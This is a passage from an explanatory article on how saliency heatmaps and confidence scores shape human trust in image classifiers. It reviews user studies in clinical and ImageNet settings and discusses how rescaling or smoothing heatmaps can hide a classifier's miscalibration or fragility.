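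People who saw explanations predicted better than those who didn't, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system's answer was wrong. The radiologists' results would suggest the opposite. One reason may be that participants made their predictions before seeing the system's answer, so the explanation couldn't make that answer more convincing, and they could take a heatmap on the wrong object as a sign of an error. If so, showing users the heatmap before the label might help, but the experiment didn't compare the two orders.

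### What people do with a confidence score

Confidence scores seem to affect trust more reliably than explanations do. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) studied both in a task where people predicted others' income. According to *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), the confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the system, while SHAP explanations had no significant effect on trust or behaviour.

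Adding a heatmap also makes little difference to how often people accept image labels. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared several displays for ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs of dogs. When shown only the classifier's confidence, people accepted 62.3% of the labels for ImageNet photographs and 66.7% for dogs. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 64.3% and 69.1%. These figures combine right and wrong labels, so they measure how often people relied on the classifier but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

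Rezaeian and colleagues studied confidence in a medical setting. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with the help of a system that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians went through five stages of ten images each:

1. no help from the system;
2. the system's class;
3. the class and the probabilities of all three classes;
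4. the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image;
5. the same, with separate markings for areas of high and low confidence.

Showing clinicians a confidence score below 90% lowered their trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing no score. They also took longer over these images. A score of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.169), though the paper's abstract describes the increase as substantial.

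The paper also reports that high confidence made the clinicians' diagnoses slightly less accurate and suggests that they relied on the system too much. However, the drop is only 1.5 percentage points, and the same table shows a drop of 8.7 points for low confidence, which isn't statistically significant. Images with low confidence were probably also harder, and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. The safest conclusion is that clinicians became more cautious when the system reported low confidence. They also reported more stress when the tumour was marked than when they saw the class alone.

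*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation, in a text task with about 200 people. The kind of explanation made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions (on average 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7) or to how much they said they relied on the AI. They felt more confident when the AI was more certain, so they may have used the level of certainty and got little more from an explanation of it. A map of the doubtful parts of a photograph might be more useful, because a user can look at those parts again, but this text experiment couldn't test that.

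### Heatmaps that look equally sure

If people judge an answer partly by its heatmap, a heatmap that looks the same at any confidence could mislead them. In the toy classifier, rescaling each heatmap to its strongest pixel produces identical heatmaps for a dim picture classified with 55% confidence and a brighter version classified with 99%.

If the classifier is well calibrated, 45 of every 100 answers at 55% confidence are wrong, compared with 1 in 100 at 99%. Someone who sees only the rescaled heatmaps can't tell these answers apart. The heatmaps might even make the less confident answer more convincing, just as explanations made a classifier's wrong answers more convincing to the radiologists.

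Putting all heatmaps on one scale can mislead people in a different way. Probability gradients shrink as confidence nears 100%, so the colours fade. A user who takes strong colours to mean certainty would then trust the less certain answer more. Fading therefore helps only if the strength of the colours shows the amount of evidence and the user knows this.

Printing the confidence beside the heatmap is simpler, and the studies above suggest that people pay attention to it. But the number must be well calibrated. In the earlier study of chest X-rays from another hospital, recalibration made the networks more confident in their mistakes, and the heatmaps had the same pattern for wrong findings as for right ones. A user would have found both the number and the heatmap reassuring even when the network was wrong.

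### Heatmaps that jump

A jump between two similar pictures can lead users astray or warn them of a real problem, depending on the classifier:

| | Steady heatmaps | Jumping heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is steady | User trusts a sound classifier | User distrusts a sound classifier |
| Classifier is fragile | User trusts a fragile classifier | User distrusts a fragile classifier |

Smoothing the heatmaps moves users from the right column to the left, which is good if the classifier is sound but bad if it is fragile. In the earlier example, the score starts to rise steeply at a brightness of 1. The plain gradient jumps from 0 to 100 between brightnesses of 0.995 and 1.005, so the user can see that there is a sharp threshold. When the gradient is averaged over half a unit on either side, it moves only from 49.5 to 50.5, and the user no longer has that warning.

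Users can't easily tell which row of the table applies to them. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heatmap looks wrong, people can't be sure whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. They consider misplaced trust in a flawed model more serious than lost trust in a good one. That seems right for medical images, where a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed, though a hospital that abandons a sound classifier because of its erratic heatmaps may also miss some tumours.

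People may also judge heatmaps by superficial qualities. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that people who don't engage deeply with an explanation may go by cues such as how fluent it is. A smooth, tidy heatmap could have the same effect as fluent prose. A think-aloud study in the same paper found that inconsistencies within a language model's explanation affect how much people rely on it. An inconsistency can be useful to someone who notices it, but a user who sees one photograph at a time won't notice that the heatmap would have changed abruptly if the photograph had been slightly different.

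Developers could reveal such jumps by showing the class, confidence and heatmap for several slightly altered copies of the photograph. If the class changes or the confidence shifts sharply between copies, the user has good reason to distrust the classifier, even if the heatmaps are steady. If only the heatmap shifts sharply, the explanation method is the more likely cause, as in the earlier example of the maximum of two inputs.
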